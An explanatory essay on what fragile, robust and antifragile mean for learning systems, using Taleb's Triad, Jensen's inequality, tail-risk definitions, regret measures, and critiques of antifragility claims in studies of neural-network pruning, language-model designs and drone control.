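# Fragile, robust and antifragile learning systems: how they differ when things go wrong

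## What do fragile, robust and antifragile mean for a system that learns?

A system is fragile if a setback leaves it worse off, robust if it stays about the same, and antifragile if it ends up better. Suppose a student fails a practice exam three months before the real one. Her response is fragile if she decides she is bad at mathematics, stops doing the exercises and fails the real exam too. It is robust if she carries on as before and gets the mark she would have got anyway. It is antifragile if she goes through the paper, finds that half her lost points came from one misunderstanding about fractions, corrects it, and does better in the real exam than if the practice exam had gone well. A chess program that loses a game or a hospital that gives a patient the wrong drug can also end up worse, about the same or better.

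A learning system is anything that changes its later behaviour in response to experience, whether a program, a person, an organisation or an evolving population of bacteria. The change can be harmful, as when a student learns to give up. An adverse event is one that lowers the system's performance or threatens to, such as an error, an attack, a failed attempt or a sudden change of conditions.

A system is fragile if adverse events make it worse. It is robust if adverse events within some range leave it about as good as before, and resilient if an adverse event harms it but it can recover its earlier performance. It is antifragile if adverse events within some range make it better than it would have been without them. This is a stricter test than being better than before, because a system that learns may improve anyway, as most students do over three months.

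### The glass, the rock and the Hydra

The word "antifragile" comes from Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an options trader who became a professor of risk engineering. In a short essay, *Antifragility* (2011), he explained the idea with parcels. A parcel of glassware is stamped "handle with care". Its opposite would be stamped "please mishandle", because rough treatment would improve the contents. Taleb argued that "robust" and "solid", the words people would probably give as the opposite of "fragile", describe the middle of this scale, and that the far end had no name.

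Taleb's book *Antifragile* (2012) starts from a definition of the fragile as whatever loses from volatility, with household examples such as picture glass, the television and the china in the cupboard. A teacup is fragile in this sense because an earthquake can break it but can't improve it. Taleb traces the idea to looking at an ugly teacup, in a talk whose transcript the Stanford entrepreneurship programme STVP published as *How Things Gain from Disorder* (2024).

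Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, a blogger's summary of Taleb's book, illustrates fragile, robust and antifragile with a glass, a rock and the Hydra. The glass does better the less anyone disturbs it. The rock does about equally well either way. The Hydra, a serpent in Greek myth, grows more heads the more a hero tries to harm it. The rock is a helpful addition, though Taleb's own table of examples uses the Phoenix for "robust", and the only rock among its myths, the one that hangs over Tantalus, is listed under "fragile".

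That table, which Taleb calls the Triad, sorts subjects from medicine to politics into three columns, for fragile, robust and antifragile. The row most relevant to learning is the one on mistakes, which in the 2011 essay reads "Hates mistakes", "Mistakes are just information" and "Loves mistakes". (For a bridge or a bank, "hates" means "loses from" and "loves" means "gains from".) The book's table, in the German edition *Antifragilität* (2013), keeps these three cells but adds to the last one the reason that the mistakes are small and do little damage. Another row describes the mistakes themselves as rare, large and irreversible on the fragile side, and small and reparable on the antifragile side. Taleb therefore advises in *Antifragile* moving towards the third column by making one's mistakes "numerous and small in harm".

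Antifragile systems benefit from only some errors, which Taleb calls "a certain class of errors". By his quick test, something is antifragile if it has more to gain than to lose from random events, and fragile if it has more to lose than to gain. He also describes antifragility mathematically as convexity, meaning a response curve that bends upward.

Taleb defines antifragility more broadly than as a gain from adverse events. His "disorder family" has sixteen members, including uncertainty, volatility, error, stressors and time, and he holds that antifragile systems gain to some degree from almost all of them. Volatility includes lucky breaks, so a firm that profits from them but learns nothing from its failures might pass Taleb's test of asymmetry without ever gaining from an adverse event.

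### Robust and resilient

Taleb uses "robust" and "resilient" almost interchangeably. "The resilient resists shocks and stays the same; the antifragile gets better," he writes in the book's prologue, and his middle column includes both kinds of system. The Phoenix burns to ash and rises again as it was. By the definitions above, it is resilient rather than robust because it recovers from damage instead of avoiding it. The 2011 table likewise puts "Recovery" in the robust column for the human body.

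Engineers have more reason to distinguish robustness from resilience. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) repeats a definition in which robustness means enduring stress with neither harm nor gain, while resilience means adapting to stress and staying the same. De Florio (2014), in *Antifragility = Elasticity + Resilience + Machine Learning*, draws a similar distinction for computers that must keep pace with a changing environment. In what he calls elasticity, the designers work out the worst case beforehand and build in enough spare capacity to mask the disturbance, so the system needs no elaborate reaction. In what he calls resilience, the system monitors how far it is drifting from its specification, models how the drift is affecting it, then plans and carries out a correction. Resilience takes more resources to design and run, but it may be the only defence when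 conditions move outside what the designers foresaw.

If the student has practised so much that a sleepless night does not lower her mark, she is robust to sleepless nights, but if she loses ten points and recovers by the following week, she is resilient. A teacher who sees only her end-of-term marks could not tell which she is.

Both ideals are somewhat awkward for a learner, because both aim at staying the same. In another paper, *Systems, Resilience, and Organization* (2014), De Florio argues that resilience requires a system to keep its identity, but that as the environment changes, the system may benefit from becoming something else, as species do in evolution. He proposes replacing "being at work while staying the same" with "being at work while getting better".

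### Fragile to what, and by when?

Taleb warns that the terms fragile, robust and antifragile are relative: an artisan is more antifragile than a small business owner, and a rock star is more antifragile than any artisan. De Florio similarly argues that resilience comes from the match between a system and the conditions it meets. To classify a system, one has to specify at least the kind of event, its size, how performance is measured, and over what period.

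A system can withstand or even benefit from one kind of stress and be fragile to another. Taleb's example is a boxer who gets stronger with every fight but breaks down when his girlfriend leaves him. His counterexample is a frail old widow in the Lebanese civil war who scolded armed militiamen over a broken window, though a single bullet would have killed her. De Florio gives a mechanical example, the flight control system on the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket. Its simple, fixed responses made it lean and cheap, but also tied it closely to the conditions its designers had assumed. The actual flight conditions were different, and that mismatch set off the chain of events that ended in the rocket's failure.

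The same kind of event can help or harm a system depending on its size. Physical strain benefits the body only up to a point, and Taleb gives a fall from the Tower of Babel as an example of too much. The certification white paper compares antifragility with hormesis, in which small doses of a poison leave cells or organisms better off overall. But small shocks are not always the safer ones. Taleb mentions investment portfolios that are slightly fragile to a small fall in the market but not to an extreme one.

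The role of the performance measure is harder to see in the boxer example, because the event and the measure change together (punches and strength in one half, heartbreak and composure in the other). But even a single event can help by one measure and harm by another. A boxer who learns from a punch to hold his guard higher improves his record, but the punch may still damage his brain. Mithridatism, the practice of taking small doses of a poison to build up tolerance, is hard to place in Taleb's table for the same reason. It is listed under "antifragile" in the 2011 essay and under "robust" in the book. Both are reasonable, because the poison-taker becomes better at surviving poison but perhaps no healthier in any other way.

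The measurement period alone can change whether a system counts as fragile, robust or antifragile. Suppose the student scores 70 out of 100 on a weekly test and would gain a point a week if left alone. Instead, she fails the practice exam, abandons a method she has used for years and learns a new one. Her score drops to 62 the next week, then rises by four points a week until week four and by two points a week after that.

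| Week | Score after the failed exam | Score without it | Difference that week | Difference in total points so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 71 | 9 behind | 9 behind |
| 4 | 74 | 74 | level | 18 behind |
| 8 | 82 | 78 | 4 ahead | 8 behind |
| 10 | 86 | 80 | 6 ahead | 3 ahead |

Someone who judges her after one week will call her fragile. After four weeks the failure seems to have made no difference, and after ten she looks antifragile. In week three she is back at her old score of 70, so she has recovered by the usual definition, but she is three points below where she would have been without the failure. In week eight the answer depends on whether one looks at her latest score or at all the points she has earned since the failure. None of these dates is the right one in general. If the real exam falls in week three, the failed practice exam has lowered her mark, even if it might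 have helped her by the summer.

A longer period also brings more events, which is why Taleb lists time as a form of disorder. A system benefits from time if each error does limited harm and small errors teach it something. Taleb notes that grandmothers call this experience. A fragile system eventually breaks. *Preparing for Black Swans* (2024) applies antifragility to machine learning and defines it through regret, which is how much worse a learner did than a chosen standard of comparison. The paper also looks for antifragility in a system's response to stressors over time, so one good recovery is weak evidence of it.

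### What learning adds

A system can be fragile, robust or antifragile without learning. A rock is robust, and the antifragile Hydra regrows its heads by a fixed rule, as far as the myth tells us. Learning can move a system from one category of the Triad to another, whereas without it a system will usually stay where it is.

The student who was overwhelmed by her first failed exam may learn from a teacher how to go through a marked paper, and then benefit from her next failure. She has changed how she responds to failure, as well as what she knows about fractions. A learner can also become more fragile. Taleb argues that complex systems in general weaken when shielded from stress, as muscles waste during a month in bed. He also argues that optimisation makes systems fragile by removing redundancy and spare parts. If he is right, a learner that spends years adapting to steady conditions could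 become both very good and rather fragile through learning alone.

This makes the middle cell of the row on mistakes, "Mistakes are just information", a strange position for a learner to stay in. Information is useless to the student if it never changes what she does. If it does, her results will normally get better or worse, and she stays robust only if the lesson helps her about as much as the mistake hurt her, a condition that doesn't apply to a rock because it doesn't learn.

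The title of De Florio's paper is a formula for building an antifragile machine from elasticity, resilience and machine learning. The machine uses elasticity to mask small disturbances and resilience to replan when conditions turn unsafe. It learns by ranking each response against earlier ones and updating its plans. De Florio conjectured that such a system would learn from each threat how to meet worse ones, but left simulations for later work.

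Many programs called learning systems stop learning from their errors once they are in use. Engineers train them on many examples, fix the result and deploy it. During training the program makes many errors, and each batch of them adjusts it, which is presumably why the certification white paper notes that some may claim the random element in deep learning as a case of antifragile design. After training, the program is closer to robust or fragile. It can withstand a strange input or fail on it, but it will respond to the same input in the same way tomorrow. The white paper limits its discussion to robustness and resilience for systems trained in advance, and treats antifragility as a long-term goal.

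Whether such a program counts as a learner depends on whether the system includes its engineers. The program alone does not learn from a failure in use, but the program together with the engineers who collect its failures and retrain it may well do so. The same question arises with bacteria, whose drug resistance is one of Taleb's examples of antifragility. An antibiotic kills the susceptible bacteria, and the survivors multiply into a strain that the drug no longer stops, so it is the population that becomes more resistant.

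## How can a system gain from variation without learning?

The Hydra regrows its heads by a fixed rule, and such a rule can be enough for a system to do better under varied conditions than under steady ones without learning anything. This happens when the response curves upward, so that each equal increase in the input adds more benefit than the last. Suppose a drug always gives a benefit of 0 at a dose of 0, 1 at a dose of 1 and 4 at a dose of 2. A patient who takes a dose of 1 every day gets a benefit of 1 a day. A patient who alternates between doses of 0 and 2 takes the same amount of the drug over time, but gets a benefit of 0 one day and 4 the next, an average of 2 a day.

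With a different drug, alternating can be a mistake:

| Benefit at doses 0, 1 and 2 | Shape of the response | Steady dose of 1 | Alternating 0 and 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 4 | bends upward (convex) | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| 0, 2, 4 | straight | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0, 3, 4 | bends downward (concave) | 3 | 2 | −1 |

Mathematicians call this Jensen's inequality. If a response curve is convex, the average response is at least as high as the response to the average dose, and if the curve is concave, it is at most as high. The difference between the two is the Jensen gap. Denny (2019), in *Performance in a variable world*, approximates the gap as half the curvature of the response (its second derivative) times the variance of the dose. The first drug's benefit is the square of the dose, so its curvature is 2. A dose that alternates between 0 and 2 has a variance of 1, so the gap is 1, as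 in the table. Because variance grows with the square of the swing, doubling the swing makes the gap about four times as large, as long as the curvature stays about the same.

Some medical treatments seem to work this way. *Working With Convex Responses* (Taleb and West, 2022) notes that continuous high pressure from a ventilator harms patients, but occasional spikes can help reopen collapsed air sacs in the lungs. It also cites an experiment in which weekly doses of a cancer drug reduced tumours more than the same total amount given daily. That fits a convex response, but tumours can also evolve resistance during treatment, so convexity may not fully explain the result.

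Variation can help one party and harm another, so it matters whose benefit the curve measures. *A concept of antifragility for dynamical systems* (Sontag, 2024) applies Jensen's inequality to the growth rate of a tumour. Suppose the tumour grows at a rate of 0.5 a week without a drug, 0 at a dose of 1 and −0.1 at a dose of 2, which is a convex curve. At a steady dose of 1, the tumour stays the same size. If the doctor instead alternates equal periods at doses of 0 and 2, the average growth rate is 0.2, and after ten weeks the tumour is more than seven times as large. The tumour is antifragile to variation in the dose, and the patient is harmed by it. If the curve were concave, alternating the dose would help the patient instead.

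### Gains and losses in the tails

A coffee cup's worst day matters more than its average day. This is why Taleb and Douady (2012) define fragility by what happens in the tails of a distribution, the rare outcomes at its two ends, in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*.

Taleb and Douady define fragility using a central outcome, Ω, and a breaking point, K, below it. The system's downside volatility, s, is the average amount by which outcomes fall short of Ω, with every outcome above Ω counted as zero. The tail shortfall, ξ, is the same average with every outcome above K counted as zero. Fragility at K is the rate at which ξ grows with s, ∂ξ/∂s. Taleb and Douady call this rate a tail vega, after the option traders' term for sensitivity to volatility.

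Tail losses can grow much faster than volatility. If outcomes follow a bell curve and the breaking point lies two standard deviations below the centre, widening the curve by 50% raises the volatility s by 50% but multiplies the tail loss ξ by about 4.6. By contrast, the owner of an insured house loses no more than the deductible, however bad the storm, as long as the insurer can pay. Taleb and Douady count the insured house as robust.

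Nobody knows the full distribution of the shocks that a cup will receive. Taleb and Douady avoid the need for it by proving a link between tail losses and the shape of an object's response to stress. Roughly, an object is more fragile than the outside stress alone would make it if its response bends downward in the region of losses, so that harm grows faster than the stress. They argue that everything breakable that has lasted must have such a response. The earth has close to 8,000 earthquakes a day below magnitude 2, and they do no harm. If damage were proportional to the strength of the shock, these small shocks would add up and the cup would have broken long ago. A person can also jump a millimetre many thousands of times without injury, but a single thirty-foot fall would probably injure them badly.

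This link allows a quick check without probabilities, by moving the input up and down by the same amount and comparing the results. In an example by Taleb and Douady, a government expects unemployment of 9 percent and a deficit of 200 billion. At 8 percent the deficit would be 75 billion, and at 10 percent it would be 550 billion. Those two deficits average 312.5 billion, so allowing for unemployment to be a point higher or lower adds 112.5 billion to the expected deficit.

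Antifragility requires two conditions, while fragility requires only one, so antifragility is not simply the reverse of fragility. Losses must be robust, meaning that their sensitivity to volatility stays below some bound. Gains must grow with volatility at least as much as they would if the response were linear. A gambler with a small chance of a fortune and no limit on debts could meet the condition on gains but fail the one on losses.

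### Why the gain has limits

In a convex response, each extra unit of dose adds more than the last, and no finite system can sustain this indefinitely. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) points out that a large enough shock exhausts any buffer, so antifragility holds only within some range.

Many responses in medicine are S-shaped. Taleb and West explain that a smooth response that starts from a floor has to bend upward at first, and one that approaches a ceiling has to bend downward. They use the Hill function, a standard curve in pharmacology. Its bend reverses at the dose C × ((n − 1)/(n + 1))^(1/n), where C is the dose with half the maximum effect and n sets how steep the curve is. For a drug with C = 10, n = 2 and a maximum effect of 100, this dose is about 5.8. Varying the dose below that point raises the average effect. For example,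 a steady dose of 2.5 has an effect of 5.9, while alternating between 0 and 5 averages 10. Above that point, variation lowers the average, so a steady dose of 20 has an effect of 80, but alternating between 10 and 30 averages 70.

Most organisms can gain very little from variation in temperature. Denny describes a typical curve of metabolic rate against body temperature, which bends upward only near the coldest temperature the organism can tolerate. In his hypothetical example, an animal held at 26 °C has a metabolic rate of 4.8 watts per kilogram. Its average rate is lower if its temperature alternates between 21 and 31 °C, and lower still between 16 and 36 °C. Denny assumes that the animal dies if its temperature ever leaves the tolerable range.

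A gain from variation is different from hormesis, the benefit of a small dose of poison. In *Herbivore Immunity Exhibits a Biphasic Relationship with Plant Defense Toxin Concentrations*, Ghosh, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that cabbage looper caterpillars fed 0.5 milligrams of xanthotoxin, a plant poison, per gram of food had about 59 percent more circulating immune cells than caterpillars on a toxin-free diet. This advantage did not extend to high doses. A response that rises and then falls curves downward around its peak, so swings around the best steady dose would lower a caterpillar's average response, even though some poison is better than none.

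A breaking point makes averages misleading in another way. If the larger dose of the first drug has a 5 percent chance of killing the patient each time, only about 8 percent of patients will survive fifty large doses, though the average benefit among the survivors may look very good. As Taleb and West write, "to do well one must first survive". For the same reason, Taleb and Douady require a robust left tail before they call anything antifragile.

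Animal populations face the same problem. *Jensen's Inequality and the Impact of Short-Term Environmental Variability* describes how fluctuations can push a population down to numbers at which it becomes vulnerable to extinction, and how they can also directly lower its long-term growth rate. The growth rate falls because yearly changes multiply. If a population grows by half one year and shrinks by half the next, its average yearly change is zero, but it ends up at 75 percent of its original size.

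A system can sometimes gain from volatility that ruins some of its parts. In the economic model of *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), volatility destroys some firms and moves their market share to better adapted ones. Limited liability stops the owners from losing more than they put in, so the combined response of all the firms is convex and the economy as a whole gains from the volatility.

### Curvature and learning are independent

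A financial option is a simple example of a gain from variation. A call option gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy a share at a fixed price, say 100. If the share stands at 100 when the option expires, the option is worth nothing. If the share is equally likely to stand at 90 or 110, the holder makes either nothing or 10, an average of 5. If it is equally likely to stand at 80 or 120, the average is 10. The holder pays for the option in advance, and so profits only if the share rises above 100 by more than the option's price.

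The option gains from volatility without learning, since its terms never change. The gain comes from rises in the share price, while a fall can cost the holder no more than the price of the option. Each fall still makes the option worth less, so it isn't antifragile to adverse events.

Conversely, a learner may lose from every shock and still improve afterwards. *Beyond Resilience* (Flowerday, Papa and Flowerday, 2026), a paper on cyberattacks against infrastructure, measures the two effects separately. Jensen gain compares how an unchanged system performs under varied stress and under steady stress. Post-disruption gain compares how the system performs under the same stress before and after it adapts.

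In their worked example, a system performs at 1 − 0.3ε² under a stress ε that varies between −0.5 and 0.5. This curve is concave, and its Jensen gain is −0.025. After adapting, the system performs at 1 + 0.2ε², and the Jensen gain becomes positive (0.017). The post-disruption gain is 0.5ε², so the adapted system does better at every level of stress except zero, where the two perform equally.

But with a smaller adaptation, the two measures would give different results. Suppose the adapted system performs at 1 − 0.1ε². The largest stress now lowers its performance to 0.975, instead of 0.925 before. The system has clearly improved, yet every shock still hurts it and the Jensen gain is still negative. Flowerday and colleagues would not call this system antifragile, because they require both gains. It is antifragile under the definition used in *RESMETRIC* (2025), a tool for measuring resilience,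 which requires only that a system's resilience improve from one disruption to the next.

All four combinations of curvature and learning are possible:

| | Loses from variation | Gains from variation |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not learn** | A coffee cup, which large knocks can break and small ones cannot improve | A call option, which is worth more when the share price swings more |
| **Learns and improves** | A student who loses marks after every sleepless night, but fewer each time | The economy in *Crisis without Collapse*, which gains from volatility and also learns from each kind of crisis |

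The economy belongs in the last cell because the model has two separate mechanisms. Limited liability produces the gain from volatility. What the paper calls immune memory provides the learning, so each time a known kind of crisis returns, it is less likely to bring down the system. If the first crisis of some kind has a 10 percent chance of causing a collapse, and each repeat has at most half the chance of the one before, the chances add up to no more than 20 percent, however often the crisis returns. The paper derives the two results from different assumptions, so an economy could have either property without the other.

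Both effects can act at once in a living thing, which makes them hard to tell apart. Ghosh and colleagues designed a second caterpillar experiment that can separate them. They moved 125 caterpillars between diets every three days. Some alternated between 0 and 2 milligrams of toxin per gram, some between 0.5 and 1.5, and some between two diets that both contained 1, so the average was the same for all. They used the response curve from the steady-dose experiment to calculate the Jensen gap that each pair of diets should produce. Any difference beyond this gap must come from something other than the curve, such as a body that is still adjusted to the previous diet.

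Denny similarly warns that the Jensen calculation assumes an animal performs equally well at 26 °C whether it was just at 31 °C or 21 °C. Animals take hours or days to adjust, so their performance also depends on recent temperatures. The assumption is even less safe for a learner, because learning changes the response curve itself.

### Neural networks with parts removed

Researchers have also applied the word "antifragile" to AI systems that do not learn while under stress. *Fragility, Robustness and Antifragility in Deep Learning* (Pravin, Martino and colleagues, 2023) uses it for parts of neural networks. A neural network computes its answers from many numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts. Pravin and colleagues trained networks to recognise images, then set more and more of the parameters to zero and measured how accurate the networks remained.

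They call this procedure synaptic filtering. In its main form, a threshold rises from the lowest parameter value to the highest in 25 steps, and the filter removes every parameter below it. Two other filters work down from the top or remove one narrow band of values at a time. The researchers filtered single layers as well as whole networks. At each step they compared the accuracy with a baseline, and they added up the differences over all the steps. Their definitions then depend on a tolerance, ε:

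- **Fragile:** the sum is below −ε, so the network does worse than the baseline.
- **Robust:** the sum lies between −ε and ε.
- **Antifragile:** the sum is above ε, so the network does better than the baseline.

Pravin and colleagues tested four network designs (ResNet-18, ResNet-50, SqueezeNet v1.1 and ShuffleNet V2 x1.0) on the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR10 and Tiny ImageNet. They trained each network for 100 passes through the data, tested it after every tenth pass and averaged the results over three training runs. They also repeated the filtering on images altered by an adversarial attack, which slightly changes the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error. They made the attack just strong enough to halve the accuracy.

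The first and last layers were fragile in every network on every image set. Antifragile layers appeared in ResNet-50 on all three image sets, and in ResNet-18 and ShuffleNet on MNIST and CIFAR10. Some layers of ResNet-18 were surprisingly dispensable. The network still worked fairly well after the researchers removed all the parameters in one of them, because the next processing step rescales its input with statistics stored during training and so still passes on some useful features.

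Whether "antifragile" is the right word depends on the baseline, which falls in proportion to the share of parameters removed. If the filter has removed 40 percent of a layer's parameters, the baseline is 60 percent of the original accuracy. A network that keeps 80 percent of its accuracy at that point counts towards antifragility, even though it has lost a fifth of its accuracy. Pravin and colleagues occasionally saw removal improve accuracy, but a layer can be labelled antifragile without any such improvement. "Less damaged than expected" would often be a fairer description, and most engineers would probably call such a layer redundant.

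The label can be the opposite of Taleb and Douady's. A network might have 100 percent accuracy when intact, 80 percent with half its parameters removed and 0 with all of them removed. Its accuracy at the halfway point is above the baseline, so it is labelled antifragile. But if it spends half its time intact and half with no parameters, its accuracy averages only 50 percent, compared with 80 percent when half the parameters are always missing. By Jensen's inequality, the network loses from variation, which makes it fragile in Taleb and Douady's sense.

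Pravin and colleagues also retrained networks while leaving the fragile layers unchanged. The retrained ResNet and ShuffleNet models were more accurate on attacked images than models with ordinary training, and the improvement was greater on CIFAR10 and Tiny ImageNet than on MNIST. This result is useful, but it doesn't settle the question about the word. The researchers used a different score to choose the layers for retraining, one that compares filtered accuracy on clean and attacked images and does not use the falling baseline. The improvement also came from further training, which is a form of learning.

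### Language models under stress

The second case comes from a bank's research laboratory. In *When Stress Becomes Signal*, de la Chica, Vera and Rodíguez (2026) introduced a test called CAFE (Cognitive Antifragility Framework for Evaluation). They wrote 50 prompts that each asked for a risk assessment of a bank, and made ten altered versions of each, 500 in all. The alterations added contradictions, extra detail, ambiguous references and out-of-date figures in varying amounts. One altered prompt described a bank's capital as both comfortably above target and below the level that triggers a recovery plan.

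Five designs built from language models answered the prompts. The flat design used a single model. The hierarchical design divided the task among four specialists. In the debate design, an optimist and a pessimist argued before an arbitrator. The meta-adaptive design added a controller that could prompt for a stricter answer. The ensemble combined the work of three independent analysts. An automatic judge then scored each answer from 0 to 1 on four qualities, such as coherence and how well it handled contradictions.

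Every design did much worse on the altered prompts, and every design had a positive Jensen gap:

| Design | Quality, clean prompts | Quality, altered prompts | Relative drop | Jensen gap | Typical error of fitted curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.831 | 0.566 | 31.8% | 0.079 | 0.104 |
| Hierarchical | 0.814 | 0.547 | 32.8% | 0.087 | 0.116 |
| Debate | 0.834 | 0.553 | 33.7% | 0.078 | 0.113 |
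| Meta-adaptive | 0.821 | 0.553 | 32.6% | 0.081 | 0.115 |
| Ensemble | 0.840 | 0.543 | 35.4% | 0.098 | 0.129 |

This gap compares two spreads of stress, whereas the gap in the drug example would compare quality under varied stress with quality under steady stress. De la Chica and colleagues first fitted curves that predict the judge's scores from the amounts of stress in a prompt. For each answer, they then used the curves to find the amounts of stress that would best explain its scores, with a mild pull towards the true amounts. The gap is the spread of these reconstructed amounts minus the spread of the amounts they had actually put in. A positive gap means that, judging by the answers, the stress looked more varied than it was.

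Jensen's name applies here because variance is the Jensen gap for the function x², which is why the first drug's gap equalled the variance of its doses. The researchers chose the convex function in CAFE to measure spread, so a positive gap is not evidence that the language models themselves respond convexly to stress.

De la Chica and colleagues write that the designs did not improve under stress, and they call the results "antifragility-compatible" rather than antifragile. They see the extra spread as structured variation that a future learning mechanism could exploit, for example by sending contradictory prompts to the debate design.

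Noise could also explain the extra spread. If the judge's scores vary for reasons unrelated to the stress, the backward calculation will tend to convert some of that variation into false differences in stress, which spreads out the reconstructed amounts. On average, the fitted curves explained slightly less than half of the variation in the scores, so much of the rest could be noise. The last two columns of the table also support this explanation. The three designs with the largest errors have the three largest gaps, in the same order, while the flat and debate designs have almost equal gaps. Five designs are too few to prove this, but the reported confidence intervals do not rule it out. Although they all lie above zero, they come from resampling the same data, which would not remove a bias that pushes every gap upward.

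It would also be odd to reward this measure. If a design handled every alteration perfectly, its scores would never change. They would then contain no information about stress, the backward calculation would return the true amounts, and the gap would be zero. CAFE would class this design as only resilient, below the ensemble, whose quality dropped the most of the five.

So the study does not show antifragility in either sense. None of the designs stored anything from one prompt that could help with the next, so they could not have improved by learning. The study also did not test for gain from variation, because it compared altered prompts with clean ones. In the drug example, this is like comparing varied doses with no dose. A test of curvature would need a third set of prompts, all with the same medium amount of stress, to see whether average quality was higher on the varied set than on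 the steady one.

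## How can getting better through adversity be defined exactly?

Whether a learner has become better depends on the comparison. It can be better than it was last month, closer to the best possible result, or better than it would have been without the adverse event, and one of these can be true when another is false. Two of the most exact definitions for learning machines use regret, which measures how far the learner falls short of a chosen standard, such as the best possible result.

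### Fixed and moving standards

Suppose a baker decides every morning what share of her loaves will be rye. For 50 days her customers want no rye, and for the next 50 they want only rye. Her loss each day is the square of the difference between the share she bakes and the share they want, so it is 1 when she is completely wrong and 0.25 when half her loaves are rye.

Static regret compares her total cost with that of the best single choice, picked with hindsight and kept for all 100 days. Here that choice is half rye, which costs 25. Dynamic regret compares her total cost with that of a standard that may change from day to day. The most demanding standard is to bake exactly what the customers want each day, which costs nothing.

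| What the baker does | Total cost | Static regret | Dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bakes half rye | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Never bakes rye | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Switches to rye four days late | 4 | −21 | 4 |

The baker who always bakes half rye has no static regret, although she never adapts. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) uses the same costs, apart from a constant, to show that the difference between the static and dynamic standards can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A guarantee on dynamic regret is therefore strictly stronger than one on static regret, as the textbook *Online Learning* (2019) points out.

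A moving standard can also be too strict. If the customers' wishes depend on a coin toss every morning, the baker can do no better than to bake half rye, for a loss of 0.25 a day, while a standard that uses every toss in advance has no loss. If she copies yesterday's demand, she will be completely wrong on half the days, and her loss will average 0.5 a day. Zhang, Lu and Zhou (2018), in *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments*, warn that chasing each round's best choice leads to overfitting, which means mistaking noise for a pattern. Their version of dynamic regret allows a comparison with any sequence of choices, including one that never changes.

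### Regret that grows more slowly than change

In *Preparing for Black Swans*, Ming Jin defines antifragility by how dynamic regret responds to change. The definition has three parts:

- **The amount of variation, V.** One way to measure it is to add up how far the standard moves from round to round. The baker's standard moves once, from no rye to all rye, so V is 1.
- **The order, K.** The standard stays the same within each block of K rounds and may change only between blocks. Order 1 is the hardest, because the standard may then change every round.
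- **The response.** A learner is antifragile of order K if its dynamic regret against every such standard is sublinear, meaning that it becomes negligible per round in the long run, and is a strictly concave function of V that never rises above V itself.

A strictly concave curve flattens as it rises. The square root is an example, at least once V has reached 1. When variation rises from 100 to 400, regret rises only from 10 to 20. More variation still increases regret, but less than proportionally.

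Suppose demand at the bakery switches between no rye and all rye every few weeks, and the baker always notices a day late. If each switch adds 1 to her regret, a hundred switches add 100. Her regret grows in proportion to the number of switches, so she isn't antifragile, however promptly she reacts. If it grew with the square root of that number instead, the first 100 switches would add 10 in total and the next 300 only another 10. To achieve that, she would have to learn something from the early switches that reduces the regret from later ones, such as what usually happens before a switch.

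It is less clear whether this counts as a gain. The learner's total regret never falls as variation rises, so it would be lowest if nothing varied. The gain comes from convexity. Regret is a cost, so a regret curve that bends downward means a benefit curve that bends upward. The learner therefore does slightly better when variation is uneven than when it is steady at the same average. For example, variation that alternates between 100 and 400 gives an average regret of 15, while a steady 250 gives 15.8.

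Regret also can't show whether the learner itself is better or worse off, because the best possible result, against which regret is measured, changes too. Suppose a trader earns 10 out of a possible 20 in a calm market and 80 out of a possible 100 in a turbulent one. Her regret doubles from 10 to 20, yet she earns eight times as much. If a farmer harvests 90 tonnes out of a possible 100 in a good year and 35 out of a possible 40 in a drought, her regret halves from 10 to 5, but she harvests 55 tonnes less.

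Without the requirement that regret stay below V, some ordinary algorithms would come close to qualifying. Zhang and colleagues built one called Ader, which runs several copies of a simple learner at different speeds and gives more weight to the copies that have done well. Ignoring constant factors, its regret over T rounds is at most √(T(1 + P)), where P is how far the standard moves in total. Over 400 rounds, this bound is 200 if P is 99 and 400 if P is 399. The bound is concave, since about four times as much movement only doubles it. But it lies above P throughout this range, and when the standard moves in nearly every round, it reaches one point of regret per round. Jin notes that most known guarantees fail in this way once variation grows in proportion to time.

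The meaning of "sublinear" also matters. A regret of V/2 + (1 − e^(−V))/2 is strictly concave and stays below V, but it is practically a straight line, rising from 50.5 at a variation of 100 to 200.5 at 400.

### A gap that shrinks over time

Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI safety should aim for antifragility, which they define by a trend over time. They picture a fast loop and a slow loop. In the fast loop, a company that runs a spam filter, for example, keeps training the filter on the company's current picture of spam. In the slow loop, the company occasionally meets a new kind of spam and revises that picture. At each revision, there is a gap between how well the best possible policy (a rule for choosing actions) would do and how well the company's filter does, averaged over the training steps.

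Jin and Lee then average the gaps over all revisions so far. The system is antifragile if this running average falls as revisions accumulate, apart from random fluctuations, and fragile if it rises.

Suppose the gaps are 10, 2 and 4. The running averages are 10, 6 and 5.3, so the system counts as antifragile even though its latest gap is twice the one before. If the next gap is 5, the average still falls, to 5.25. A running average falls whenever the newest gap is smaller than the average so far, so one bad start can hide a long decline in performance. A good start can also hide an improvement. If the gaps are 1, 5 and 4, the running averages are 1, 3 and 3.3, so the system still counts as fragile even though it has just begun to recover.

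A stricter test, which *RESMETRIC* attributes to Grassi and colleagues, requires resilience to rise monotonically, that is, to improve every time. If a smaller gap stands for greater resilience, the series 10, 2, 4 fails this test. *RESMETRIC* gives a mixed record like this one a score between 0 and 1, and a record without a setback a score of 1 or more. It uses scores because researchers at a seminar wanted to be able to say which of two systems is more antifragile.

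A larger problem is that the definition doesn't require any adversity, and neither change would fix that. A filter with gaps of 10, 9 and 8 qualifies even if no new spam arrived and the engineers just trained it for longer.

The same problem can also affect definitions that mention adversity. *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) deals with drones whose observations an attacker distorts. It calls a system antifragile if its expected reward improves over time in response to stronger or unfamiliar attacks because it uses the variability to choose better policies. The drones have a set of policies trained against attacks of different strengths, and a switching rule learns from results which one to use. According to the paper's theorem, expected reward rises over time under an unseen attack that stays constant for long stretches or changes slowly.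 But a rule that learns which policy works best would presumably also improve without an attack. Showing that the attack helped would require a comparison with drones that were not attacked.

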